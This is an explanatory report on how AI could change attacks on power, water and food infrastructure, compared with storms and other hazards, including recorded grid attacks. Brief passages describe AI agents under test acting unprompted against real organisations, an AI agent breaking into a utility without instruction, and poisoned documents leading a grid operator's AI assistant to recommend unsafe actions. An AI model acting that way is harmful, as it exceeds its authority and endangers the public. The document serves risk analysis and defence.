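# AI-enabled attacks on power, water and food systems, compared with natural and geopolitical hazards

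## How power, water and food systems run, and what can interrupt them

Most people in industrial countries get electricity, drinking water and food through large networks that run day and night. Governments class these networks as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. Causes of failure include storms, worn-out equipment, operators' mistakes, solar activity, war and sabotage. In the 2020s, people also began to worry that AI models able to write software and operate computers would make deliberate attacks easier or more damaging. How much AI adds to the risk is hard to judge without knowing how the systems work, because their physics and backups limit the damage that an attacker or a storm can do.

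### The power grid

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power plants (and, increasingly, batteries) must at every moment supply what customers use plus what the lines lose as heat. Engineers monitor this balance through the frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference text from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares each interconnected grid to a single large machine whose generators all turn together. If customers draw more than the plants supply, the machine slows and the frequency falls, and the reverse happens if there is a surplus.

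The first defence against a sudden loss of supply is the weight of the spinning generators, which give up some of their energy of motion as they slow. For a rough calculation with invented but realistic numbers, suppose the rotors hold as much energy as the grid delivers in four seconds, and a fault removes 5% of supply. Because the stored energy varies with the square of the speed, a 60-hertz grid starts to slow by 60 × 0.05 ÷ (2 × 4), or about 0.4 hertz every second. That is too fast for an operator to react, so the next defence is also automatic. Governors, devices on the generators that work like a car's cruise control, raise output within seconds and stop the fall, but control-room software has to bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. It does so over the next one to ten minutes, using measurements collected every two to six seconds. Dispatchers then bring in reserves over minutes to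 hours. Generators fail somewhere on a large grid every day, and customers rarely notice.

The governors work without a signal from the control room, so an operator who loses the control-room software loses the slower corrections first and still has the governors, which respond fastest.

When frequency falls too steeply for the governors to stop it, automatic switches cut off preselected blocks of customers, some within a fraction of a second. Operators can also order these cuts themselves, as they did during the Texas freeze of February 2021. NERC warns that without such cuts, frequency could collapse completely and equipment could be damaged.

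Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, must also stay within limits. If it drops too low, motors draw more current and may stall, and if it rises too high, insulation breaks down. Frequency is practically the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to manage it locally. Protective relays monitor each line and generator and open a circuit breaker when a reading goes out of bounds. This works very well for an isolated fault, such as a tree falling on a line, because the line disconnects and power takes other routes. On a strained grid, however, losing one component can overload or disconnect others by changing the flows and voltages they have to bear. Engineers call this sequence a cascading failure.

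Spain and Portugal, where nearly 60 million people live, lost their entire mainland grids this way at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. It was the first European blackout of its kind. A panel of 49 experts found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected as the voltage rose, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the official inquiry by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from a British energy research centre, rejects early claims that renewable energy or a shortage of spinning mass was to blame.

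### Why a dead grid takes so long to restart

Most large power plants need electricity for their own equipment before they can generate any (Practical Engineering, *What Is A Black Start Of The Power Grid?*, 2022). Restarting a grid after a total shutdown without outside power is called a black start, and it depends on the minority of plants that can start on their own.

NESO, the operator of Great Britain's electricity system, requires a main black-start plant to start unaided and energise part of the grid within two hours of the instruction. According to NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft, the plant and the lines around it then form a "power island". Local network companies connect customers to the island in blocks, the first within two and a half hours of the declared emergency and later ones at ten-minute intervals. Plants that could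 not start alone use power from the island to start up and then join it, which allows the companies to connect larger blocks of customers. Eventually the islands connect to each other.

The blocks of load have to be small at first. Twenty megawatts of returning demand has little effect on a national grid, but on an island producing 100 megawatts it is a fifth of the output, and it arrives all at once. *Black start from DER* (Gevorgian, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes this step-by-step return of load as the way to keep voltage from going too high or too low. Restoration can still go wrong, so the Texas grid operator plans for several islands and for the possibility that some of the starting plants fail (ERCOT, *Grid Insights Black Start*, 2025).

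Britain's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* requires NESO to have arrangements in place by 31 December 2026 to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. Iberia recovered much faster from its blackout. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00, according to the trade site Power Peak Digest, even though the first attempts at black start failed. The last customers waited around 17 hours, according to UKERC. Spain, however, could draw on live grids in France and Morocco. Recovery would probably take longer in a country whose neighbours had also lost power or whose transformers had burned out.

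### Water and the need for pressure

A typical water utility draws water from a river, lake or well, treats it, and pumps it up to tanks and reservoirs. Gravity then creates the pressure that carries it to taps, even on upper floors, and to fire hydrants. The pressure also keeps the water clean by making leaks flow outward. All old pipe networks leak, and when the pressure drops, groundwater can seep in and bring microbes with it, as PBS's *Why is my city under a boil water advisory?* explains. A utility that loses pressure therefore tells customers to boil their water before anyone has found contamination.

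Lifting the notice takes days. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises the utility to find and fix the fault, restore pressure, disinfect and flush the pipes as needed, and then keep the notice in force until samples have been safe for two consecutive days.

A winter storm cut power to the water treatment plant in Richmond, Virginia, at about 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025. The Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025) found that the plant was without power for about an hour and twenty minutes, during which backup equipment failed and water flooded rooms full of pumps and electrical gear. The power company had fully restored the supply by 9:39 a.m., according to Axios' *Timeline* (2025), but the plant could not use it. Reports of dry taps began at about 2 p.m., and the city issued a boil-water notice at 4:25 p.m. Normal production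 resumed on 9 January, and the notice ended on 11 January. It covered about 230,000 city residents, according to WSLS's *‘Completely avoidable’: VDH report on Richmond’s 2025 water crisis released* (2025), and neighbouring counties had their own notices.

Stored water thus gave Richmond roughly eight hours, when construction had reduced the capacity of one reservoir. Storage elsewhere may not last as long. In *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, a study for the German parliament of the effects of a long power cut, Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010) judged that much of Germany's water storage and emergency power could cover only disturbances of less than a few hours.

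Manual operation can keep service going for longer, within limits. If the control computers fail but the plant still has electricity, trained staff can often open valves and start pumps themselves. If the electricity fails, they cannot pump a city's water uphill by hand. At Richmond, an electrician reconnected the plant to its backup feed by hand, but by then the control system had crashed and the flooding had begun. The Virginia Department of Health's engineers also found that staff had little training or practice for power cuts and lacked standard procedures, which made manual operation a weaker fallback than it would have appeared.

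### Food

The food supply has no single control room. Farms need fuel, water, feed and fertiliser, processors and dairies need electricity and clean water, and cold stores need refrigeration. Lorries or trains carry goods between them and on to the shops. Shops keep little in reserve because tills record each sale, software orders replacements, and the next delivery is usually only a day or so away. This keeps costs low and wastes little food, but a failure in the ordering software can empty shelves while the warehouse is full.

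Petermann and colleagues considered shops the weakest part of the food supply chain and expected them to sell out within a few days of a widespread power cut. Commercial warehouses hold far more food, but most of it is frozen and will keep only while the freezers run.

Other shortages take longer to show. A loss of diesel stops deliveries within days. Manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser largely from natural gas, and a shortage at planting time reduces the harvest months later. Food is easier to replace than water. A city usually depends on one or a few water treatment plants, but its food comes from thousands of producers, and lorries can bring more from regions that still have power.

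### A long power cut, hour by hour

The German study examines a power cut of at least two weeks across several states. It is a desk study from 2010, and backup equipment has changed since, but it traces the links between the systems in unusual detail. EPA's *Power Resilience Guide for Water and Wastewater Utilities* (2023) covers water systems in the United States.

In the first minutes of a power cut, electric trains, filling-station pumps and most food factories stop. Water still runs from the tanks, though customers on high ground may lose it early. Emergency generators keep the ventilation going on livestock farms. After about four hours, food in a closed household refrigerator is no longer reliably safe, according to standard US food-safety advice. In a city with Richmond's reserves, taps start to run dry after about eight hours unless generators are driving the pumps.

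After about 24 hours without power, farm generators usually run out of fuel. Pigs and chickens in sheds holding several thousand animals often die within hours of losing ventilation and water, according to Petermann and colleagues. Private traffic falls because drivers cannot get petrol. Between 24 and 48 hours, the batteries and generators at mobile-phone masts fail, so the water utility has trouble telling people to boil their water and warehouses cannot contact their shops. At 48 hours, very few cold stores still have emergency power, and a full household freezer is near the limit of how long it can keep food frozen.

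Many water utilities prepare for a power cut of two or three days. The EPA warns that they may be unable to operate fully if a cut lasts more than a week, because fuel, treatment chemicals and transport would all be running short at the same time. By then, shops would have sold out, and the German authorities would be rationing grain reserves and running communal kitchens.

Diesel connects nearly all of these failures. Generators run on it, but depots need electricity to pump it and tankers need passable roads to deliver it. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, a sewage plant on Long Island ran on generators for more than a year. Each pair of generators had 5,000 gallons of fuel storage and still needed a delivery every 24 hours. The grid also depends on other systems, because many power stations need water for steam and cooling, and repair crews need fuel, phones and food.

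The EPA calls a power cut of 30 days or more across several states a "black sky" event. The possible causes it lists are a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm, an earthquake and an extreme storm. A water utility whose generator runs out of fuel on the fourth day faces much the same problem whatever the cause, although the cause affects how long the repair will take.

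### The computers that run the equipment

All three systems rely on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The basic unit is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches pumps, valves, breakers and similar equipment. A PLC at a water tank might check the level many times a minute for years, starting a pump when the level is low and stopping it when the tank is full. Operators supervise many PLCs from a control room using supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which consists of software and communication links. Richmond's SCADA system crashed, and engineers found that its data were wrong until midnight on the first day.

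Office IT handles information such as email, payroll and customer accounts, and its managers worry first about data theft. *NIST 800-82* (2026), OT Security Notes' lecture notes on NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, stresses that the usual first priority in OT is availability. An office can restart a server overnight to install a security update, but a treatment plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and its controllers often stay in service for decades, so known flaws persist longer. Many plants also have separate safety systems that shut a process down when readings become dangerous, whatever the main controls are doing.

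An attacker can interrupt a service without reaching the operational technology (OT) that controls physical equipment. For example, a food distributor's ordering and billing systems are ordinary IT, but losing them can stop deliveries.

### Terms for comparing the dangers

An AI-enabled attack is one in which an AI model does or guides a material part of the work, whether or not a person directs it. This includes an attack by a criminal who relies on a model to write the intrusion software or interpret an unfamiliar control system, and one by an AI agent that breaks into a utility without being told to. It does not include an attack in which a criminal only has a chatbot correct the spelling in one email. People can disagree about what counts as material, and investigators often cannot tell what tools an intruder used.

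A hazard is an event or an actor that could cause harm, such as a hurricane, a solar flare or the July 2026 attacks on US water systems. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do damage, and the consequence is the harm that follows. At Richmond, the hazard was an ordinary winter storm, the vulnerability was backup equipment that nobody had properly tested, and the consequence was most of a week without safe tap water. A common way to combine the three is to multiply them. If a hazard occurs once in ten years, has a one-in-five chance of defeating the defences, and causes $50 million of damage when it defeats them, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $1 million a year. Decades of records show how often storms occur, but the frequency of attacks is mostly guesswork because attackers choose their time and learn from failure.

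Grid engineers measure the size of a power cut in customer-hours, the number of customers without service multiplied by the hours they lack it. If a million customers lose power, half of them for 4 hours and half for 20, the total is 500,000 × 4 + 500,000 × 20, or 12 million customer-hours. The measure makes very different events comparable, but it leaves out differences in the harm they cause. Each customer is an account, so a hospital counts the same as a holiday flat. An hour in a deadly freeze also counts the same as an hour in mild weather, and deaths are not counted. The measure also excludes damage to a transformer if operators can route power around it, even though the grid may be weaker for months until a replacement arrives.

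Customer-hours of lost electricity also leave out water contamination. Richmond's water treatment plant lost power for about 1.3 hours on 6 January 2025, which is 1.3 customer-hours if the plant counts as one customer. The boil-water notice that followed lasted about 115 hours and covered some 230,000 people, or more than 26 million person-hours without safe tap water.

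## What AI could change in an attack

An attacker has to get through more stages than a storm does, so the formula for expected loss needs another factor:

expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of access × chance of a physical effect given access × consequence

Access means a way into the victim's computers. A physical effect means that pumps, breakers, refrigeration or other equipment stops working as it should. Threat models, which are structured accounts of who might attack and how harm would follow, differ mainly on which of these numbers AI will raise.

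Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted hacking, two of them about disrupting infrastructure. They split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year, and combine access and effect into a single probability of success. In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven. Most of the inputs came from an AI model simulating various security experts. Nine human experts also estimated one ransomware scenario and expected a much larger increase than the AI model did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative, and the structure of their models is more useful than the numbers.

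AI might change five things about an attack. It could increase the number of capable attackers and the number of targets they can attack at once, both of which would lead to more attempts. It could also help attackers work faster and find new software flaws, which would mostly raise their chance of gaining access. Finally, it could give them process knowledge, an understanding of how a particular plant behaves and what would damage it. This would raise the chance of a physical effect and the size of the consequence.

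### Why more attempts need not mean more disasters

As an invented example, suppose that novices make 1,000 attempts a year on a country's utilities and a skilled team makes two. The novices get in 10% of the time, 1% of those break-ins have a physical effect, and each physical effect causes $1 million of damage. The team gets in half the time, 5% of its break-ins have a physical effect, and each one causes $1 billion of damage. The team's expected harm is therefore 2 × 50% × 5% × $1 billion, or $50 million a year. The table keeps that amount fixed and changes only the novices' numbers.

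| Invented case | Novices' expected harm per year | Break-ins per year, both groups | Total expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 × 10% × 1% × $1m = $1m | 101 | $51m |
| Ten times the attempts | 10,000 × 10% × 1% × $1m = $10m | 1,001 | $60m |
| Same attempts, more process knowledge | 1,000 × 10% × 5% × $20m = $100m | 101 | $150m |

When attackers make ten times as many attempts, there are ten times as many break-ins to clean up, but total expected harm rises by only 18%. Giving attackers some process knowledge triples the expected harm without adding any break-ins.

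Doubling any of the four factors doubles the product, but the last two matter more here because the extra attempts come from people who can do little once they are inside. The last two can also increase by more, since a 10% chance of access can rise at most tenfold, while a 1% chance of a physical effect can rise a hundredfold. The total depends heavily on who makes the extra attempts. If AI also let the skilled team make ten times as many, total expected harm would reach $510 million.

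### More attackers, working faster, at more sites

AI could increase the number of attackers if a lack of skill has been keeping people out. Security practitioners interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that the expertise and effort needed to attack operational technology (OT) have often discouraged hackers, and that AI is dramatically lowering that barrier. *AI in the Breach*, an account by the industrial security company Dragos of an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, describes an attacker who showed no meaningful knowledge of OT and got the missing context from an AI model.

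In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review of 226 sources, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) agree that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs. But the attacker still has to reach the target, check that the tools work and judge what to do next. They find the best evidence for attacks in which AI assists a person, and much less for AI that breaks into infrastructure entirely by itself.

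Some targets already take so little skill to attack that AI cannot add many attackers. *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity Q2 2026* (2026), from the Russian company Kaspersky's industrial-security team, ICS CERT, describes intruders who falsified fuel-tank readings at US petrol stations where the gauges had no password.

There is better evidence that AI speeds up attacks. Dragos judged that AI had cut the time needed to write attack tools from days or weeks to hours, which leaves defenders less time between a break-in on the office network and an attempt on the plant. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns of largely automated campaigns against several infrastructure sectors since at least October 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI). It describes stages from reconnaissance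 to data theft and reports no physical damage.

Speed also helps attackers less against a well-designed network. According to SANS, a security training institute, the same intrusions were slower, easier to detect and easier to manage in industrial environments with a defensible architecture. An attacker who saves a week of programming still has to get from the billing computers to the ones that control the pumps.

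AI agents could also work on many targets at once, where a human team might manage a few. In Murray and colleagues' infrastructure models, more attackers target large operators as AI improves, but successful attacks increase less against large operators than against small ones. Extra attempts per attacker were not the main cause of the increase in any of the nine models, partly because making more attempts raises an attacker's risk of arrest and requires more equipment.

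Automation already let attackers probe many industrial sites easily. Between September and November 2025, the security firm Cato Networks counted over 235,000 automated requests for data from industrial devices, sent to more than 14,000 addresses in 70 countries. Attempts to change anything came from one machine, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*.

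### New software flaws, and one flaw at many sites

AI's ability to find unknown software flaws has grown quickly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a spring 2026 analysis by the US think tank IAPS, dates the first such discovery by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, reports counted AI-found flaws in single or double digits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in open-source software in February 2026, and in April the company reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones.

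Plants are slow to repair such flaws. In a 2024 survey of 150 respondents that IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations updated their OT at least once a month. Nearly half of respondents blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and nearly half feared the downtime. Meanwhile, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. IAPS thinks AI is probably contributing to this, though it does not say how much. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that, in tests, AI helped exploit flaws in industrial controller models that water utilities use.

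Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws first, which helps where the manufacturer still issues updates and the plant installs them, but many old controllers no longer get updates. The more serious objection is that attackers seldom need a new flaw. Help Net Security describes a campaign, probably linked to Iran, in which attackers altered what US operators saw on their screens without exploiting any software flaw.

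A new flaw matters most when many sites share it. When many sites fail at once because they share a flaw, a supplier or a hazard, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If 100 waterworks each had a 1% chance a year of losing service to an attack, and the risks were independent, an average of one would fail each year. Five or more would fail in the same year only about once in 290 years, and ten or more less than once in ten million years.

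Now suppose all 100 use the same controller, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a flaw in it and uses it everywhere. The average is still one failure a year, but in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year all 100 waterworks fail together. Neighbours can lend crews, spare parts and bottled water when one utility fails, but not when all 100 fail at once.

Sites differ in their settings and defences, so a shared flaw would rarely disable all of them. It could still disable many in one year, and a yearly average would not distinguish that from the same number of failures spread over many years. AI could make such a year more likely by finding shared flaws sooner and by letting an attacker reach more sites before their owners install the fix.

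Thapa and colleagues describe another route of attack, through the utilities' own AI. If many operators rely on the same model, or on the same supplier of updates for it, compromising that model or supplier could affect all of them. In their example, someone corrupts the documents that a grid operator's AI assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe action, and a hurried engineer accepts it. They found little evidence on how such failures would spread from one system to another. Only 23 of their 226 sources dealt with this, while 157 dealt with the abilities of attackers and defenders. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often such events occur.

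### Process knowledge

A Help Net Security article makes the fullest argument that physical damage has been rare because attackers don't understand engineering. It covers Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), which found an unprecedented number of publications about targeted attacks on industrial control systems but described many of the attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

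According to Help Net Security, attackers rarely break industrial equipment because they lack engineering knowledge. Many people want to wreck a plant, and sending commands to an industrial controller has been easy for years. But someone who doesn't know which changes a machine cannot survive will usually cause only a nuisance. Learning this takes years of work in an industry, and few attackers have that experience.

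An intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed an Israeli food producer's compressors, while ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, disabled itself before it could do anything. In 2005, a sabotage program called fast16 quietly falsified the results of engineering simulations, including those of explosions. Whoever wrote it evidently knew the physics of nuclear weapons, and few attackers of any period could have done the same.

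ZionSiphon is weaker evidence than it looks. It failed because of a programming error, and its developers had not finished the part meant to act on the equipment. Whatever they knew about water treatment, they lacked skill or care as programmers, and current AI models are good at fixing code.

Damage might also be rare for other reasons. Separate safety systems may prevent it, and Sweden's minister for civil defence credited built-in protection with defeating an attack on a thermal power plant in 2025. Criminals may see no profit in broken machinery, and states may be holding back. Damage may also seem rarer than it is because some victims keep quiet. The need for process knowledge is probably a real barrier, but the other barriers would remain if AI removed it.

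The claim that AI can now supply the knowledge relies heavily on Monterrey, where the model recognised a link to the utility's industrial equipment and explained its importance to an attacker who had been looking for data to steal. Help Net Security argues that this is exactly the knowledge attackers have been short of. That seems too strong, because recognising which server leads to a plant takes knowledge of computer networks, which is very different from knowing what would damage the pumps. The attempt to reach the equipment also failed. Dragos is more cautious, saying that current models offer attackers nothing new that is specific to OT but make OT "more visible" to intruders who are already in the office network. In terms of the formula, Monterrey provides evidence about access but very little about physical effects.

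*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested AI models on multiple-choice questions from professional certification exams, where the usual pass mark is about 80%. Many of the top models passed on general OT concepts. Only one model passed on the main international standard for industrial security, with 81%. The best score on the details of one manufacturer's security products was 62.4%.

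These results fit the view that models know general principles better than particulars. But the newest models tested date from 2025, and the questions cover security practice, not how a pump or turbine behaves. By October 2026, research reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) showed continued improvement.

Kaspersky ICS CERT expects the remaining gap to close because industrial firms now use public AI models for all sorts of OT work. It argues that the models are accumulating knowledge from this work that attackers will one day exploit. This forecast assumes that what engineers type into the models ends up in later versions. Models can supply general engineering knowledge without those inputs, because textbooks already explain how refrigeration and water treatment work.

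Details of a particular site are harder to get. A plant's own files or staff may be the only source for how its operators have set its equipment, what its safety systems will tolerate and which backup is out for repair. Thapa and colleagues write that AI "does not eliminate domain barriers" between office computers and industrial plants, though it reduces the effort of crossing them. An attacker who already has the site's documents could get more help from a model than one with only a textbook question.

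Some states don't need AI to learn how a plant's equipment is controlled. Lee (2026), the chief executive of Dragos, warns in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that state-backed groups are already mapping control loops, the sensors and controllers that keep a physical process steady. AI would help most where a group wants to cause damage but doesn't know how, and least where it employs its own engineers.

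### Who attacks, and what restrains them

States are the most skilled attackers and usually have the most to lose. They break into infrastructure to spy, to put pressure on an opponent or to prepare for war. Using that access for sabotage reveals it and invites retaliation, so many intruders wait. War and the chance to deny responsibility both weaken this restraint. Swedish investigators linked the failed attack on the power plant to people believed to have ties to Russia, and the firm that handled the Israeli refrigeration case blamed a group directed by the Iranian state. AI mostly saves state attackers time, and TrendAI's *How APTs Are Weaponizing Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) found state-aligned groups using it in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of 2026.

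Criminals want to be paid, and victims pay only if they believe they can recover. Causing a regional blackout would bring criminals far more police attention than money. But their attacks can still stop physical work. Ransomware halted sugar milling and cane haulage at Mackay Sugar in Australia on 10 June 2026, and all three of its mills were running again by 26 June. A criminal who used AI to attack more companies would cause more such stoppages, without understanding the industrial process or wanting to break machinery.

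Activists want attention, and a false reading or a screenshot of a control panel may be enough to get it. They have less reason than criminals to keep the victim operating, and less reason than governments to fear retaliation. Some self-described activist groups also work for a state, so the label is not a reliable guide to what they can do.

Lone novices are the hardest to predict. They may act out of curiosity or a grudge, and fear of arrest deters them only if they expect to be caught. Some don't understand the systems they interfere with, which makes an accident more likely. In April 2026, a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes. Kaspersky ICS CERT's account of the case doesn't mention AI.

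Skill is what activists and novices most often lack, so AI that supplied it would strengthen the attackers with the weakest restraints. It would not give them a motive, and most people who could cause damage never try. But an attack does not always need a person with a motive. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 instances in which AI agents under test acted unprompted against real people and organisations, and that the institute knew of no real-world harm as a result.

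## Recorded attacks on power grids

Investigators have publicly traced three blackouts, all in Ukraine, to hackers. Of those whose duration is public, the longest lasted about six hours. All three came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they give a rough baseline for what skilled people could do to a grid without AI.

### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

On 23 December 2015, hackers switched off parts of the networks of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. More than 230,000 people lost power, according to *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT. Crews drove to the substations and restored everyone's power by hand within about six hours. The distributors then worked for months without full remote control.

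Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with a long series of attacks that included this one. Security companies call the group Sandworm. The officers have never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence, but few specialists dispute it.

The second attack hit a transmission substation near Kyiv just before midnight on 17 December 2016. The city lost about a fifth of its power, and engineers restored it by hand in a little over an hour. The prosecutors charged GRU officers with this attack too. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, so that the grid would suffer physical damage as crews restored power. That part of the attack failed because the attackers made mistakes.

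In April 2022, two months into the full-scale invasion, Ukraine reported that it had stopped another Sandworm attack, which an energy official said could have left two million people without electricity. The security company Mandiant reported in November 2023 that a later Sandworm attack had caused an outage on 10 October 2022, the same day that Russia fired missiles at infrastructure across the country. Mandiant based the attribution on the group's tools and methods, and did not publish how many customers lost power or for how long. Because the missile strikes happened at the same time, outsiders cannot tell how much the hackers added to the disruption.

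### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large combined heat and power plant that heats homes. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national incident-response team that led the investigation, describes the attacks as entirely destructive in purpose and compares them to arson.

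The results were modest. Network operators lost contact with the wind and solar farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, suspicious network activity dated back to March, but the plant's security software blocked the software that the attackers launched to destroy its data.

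The attackers caused more disruption at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August, more than seven months after the attack, that they had stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. This was the clearest physical effect of the campaign, but the operators responded quickly, the outage was short and no customers lost heat.

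Polish officials disagreed about how serious the danger had been. The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the country had come "very close to a blackout", according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Accuses Russia of Launching Major Cyberattack on Energy Grid* (2026). Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk. CERT Polska supports Tusk on the wind and solar farms, saying the grid would have remained stable in that day's conditions even if all 30 had stopped generating. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or 5% of Poland's output. Poland is part of the continental European grid, which keeps fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts.

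The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that the cyberattack on Poland's energy grid could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. Polish authorities had said the same, according to Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper*. But roughly that many customers get heat from the large plant, so the figure may refer to heat rather than electricity.

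The investigators all blamed Russia-linked hackers but disagreed about which group. ESET, a Slovak security company, named Sandworm with medium confidence because the data-destroying software resembled the group's earlier tools. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack to a group that overlaps with Sandworm, also with moderate confidence. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely matched those of a different group, Static Tundra, which the UK government identifies with Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. It considered the software's resemblance to Sandworm's earlier tools too weak to identify the attacker, though it could not rule out that Sandworm took part. One of the programs had no distinctive features that could link it to a group, because an AI model had probably written most of it.

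In July 2026, the UK and the EU formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for the attack on Poland's grid. The EU's statement, EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, gives no evidence. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that the Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations. CERT Polska's account seems stronger, since CERT Polska led the investigation and governments with their own intelligence services reached the same conclusion. It isn't conclusive, because groups can share servers just as they can copy software.

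### From access to damage

The dispute matters because Sandworm had cut power before, while nobody had publicly linked Static Tundra to a destructive attack. If CERT Polska is right, a group that had long shown an interest in energy companies turned to sabotage, which makes quiet intruders in other countries' networks more worrying.

The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed hacking group. In February 2024, US agencies including the FBI warned that the group had entered the office networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. Partly because its targets did not fit ordinary espionage, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. At one small public utility in Massachusetts, intruders stayed for around 300 days and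 took information about how the local grid was laid out and run.

China denies involvement, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, in remarks that the Americans present took as a warning over Taiwan. All this is good evidence that China wants the option of disrupting American infrastructure, but it doesn't show that China has decided to do so or that an attempt would succeed.

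An intruder in a utility's office network still has to reach the control network, work out what to switch off, get past the protective relays and then stop engineers from restoring power. The intruder can also lose access before using it, if the utility replaces a computer or the police intervene. In the winter of 2023–24, for example, the FBI removed Volt Typhoon's software from hundreds of hijacked routers. In the formula for expected harm, Volt Typhoon's intrusions are evidence about the chance of access, but the chance of a physical effect remains uncertain.

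Digital commands can break machinery. In the Aurora test of 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory sent commands that made a large diesel generator shake, smoke and stop within minutes, damaged beyond use. They had chosen the machine, prepared the test and faced no defenders, so we can't infer from it how often an outsider would succeed or whether anyone could destroy many generators at once. But such physical damage could extend an outage from a few hours to weeks.

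### Caracas and other unclear cases

Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026 as US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", and many news reports took this to mean a cyberattack. Former officials and security experts told Axios that the outage looked like a military cyber operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). Unnamed US officials told the New York Times that such an operation had cut power to most of the city for a few minutes, while some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was seized were without it for three days. Goodin was sceptical of the account in *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (2026).

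Physical damage is a simpler explanation than hacking for at least some of the outages. Videos and photographs show bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil at Caracas substations, and experts who reviewed the material for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* said this damage alone could account for the loss of power. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital-rights advocate, told CyberScoop that her team in the country had seen no widespread blackout. Neither the Pentagon nor US Cyber Command had confirmed that hacking caused the outage.

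Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, has since told the Senate that his staff contributed "cyber effects" to the mission, but he did not specify them in that passage. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that they could have been reconnaissance, disruption or both, and that Venezuela's power system had been failing for years. The US has therefore confirmed that cyber operations played a role in the raid, but not that they caused a blackout. Even if the unnamed officials are right, hacking would best explain the outages that lasted minutes, while gunfire and explosives would best explain those that lasted days.

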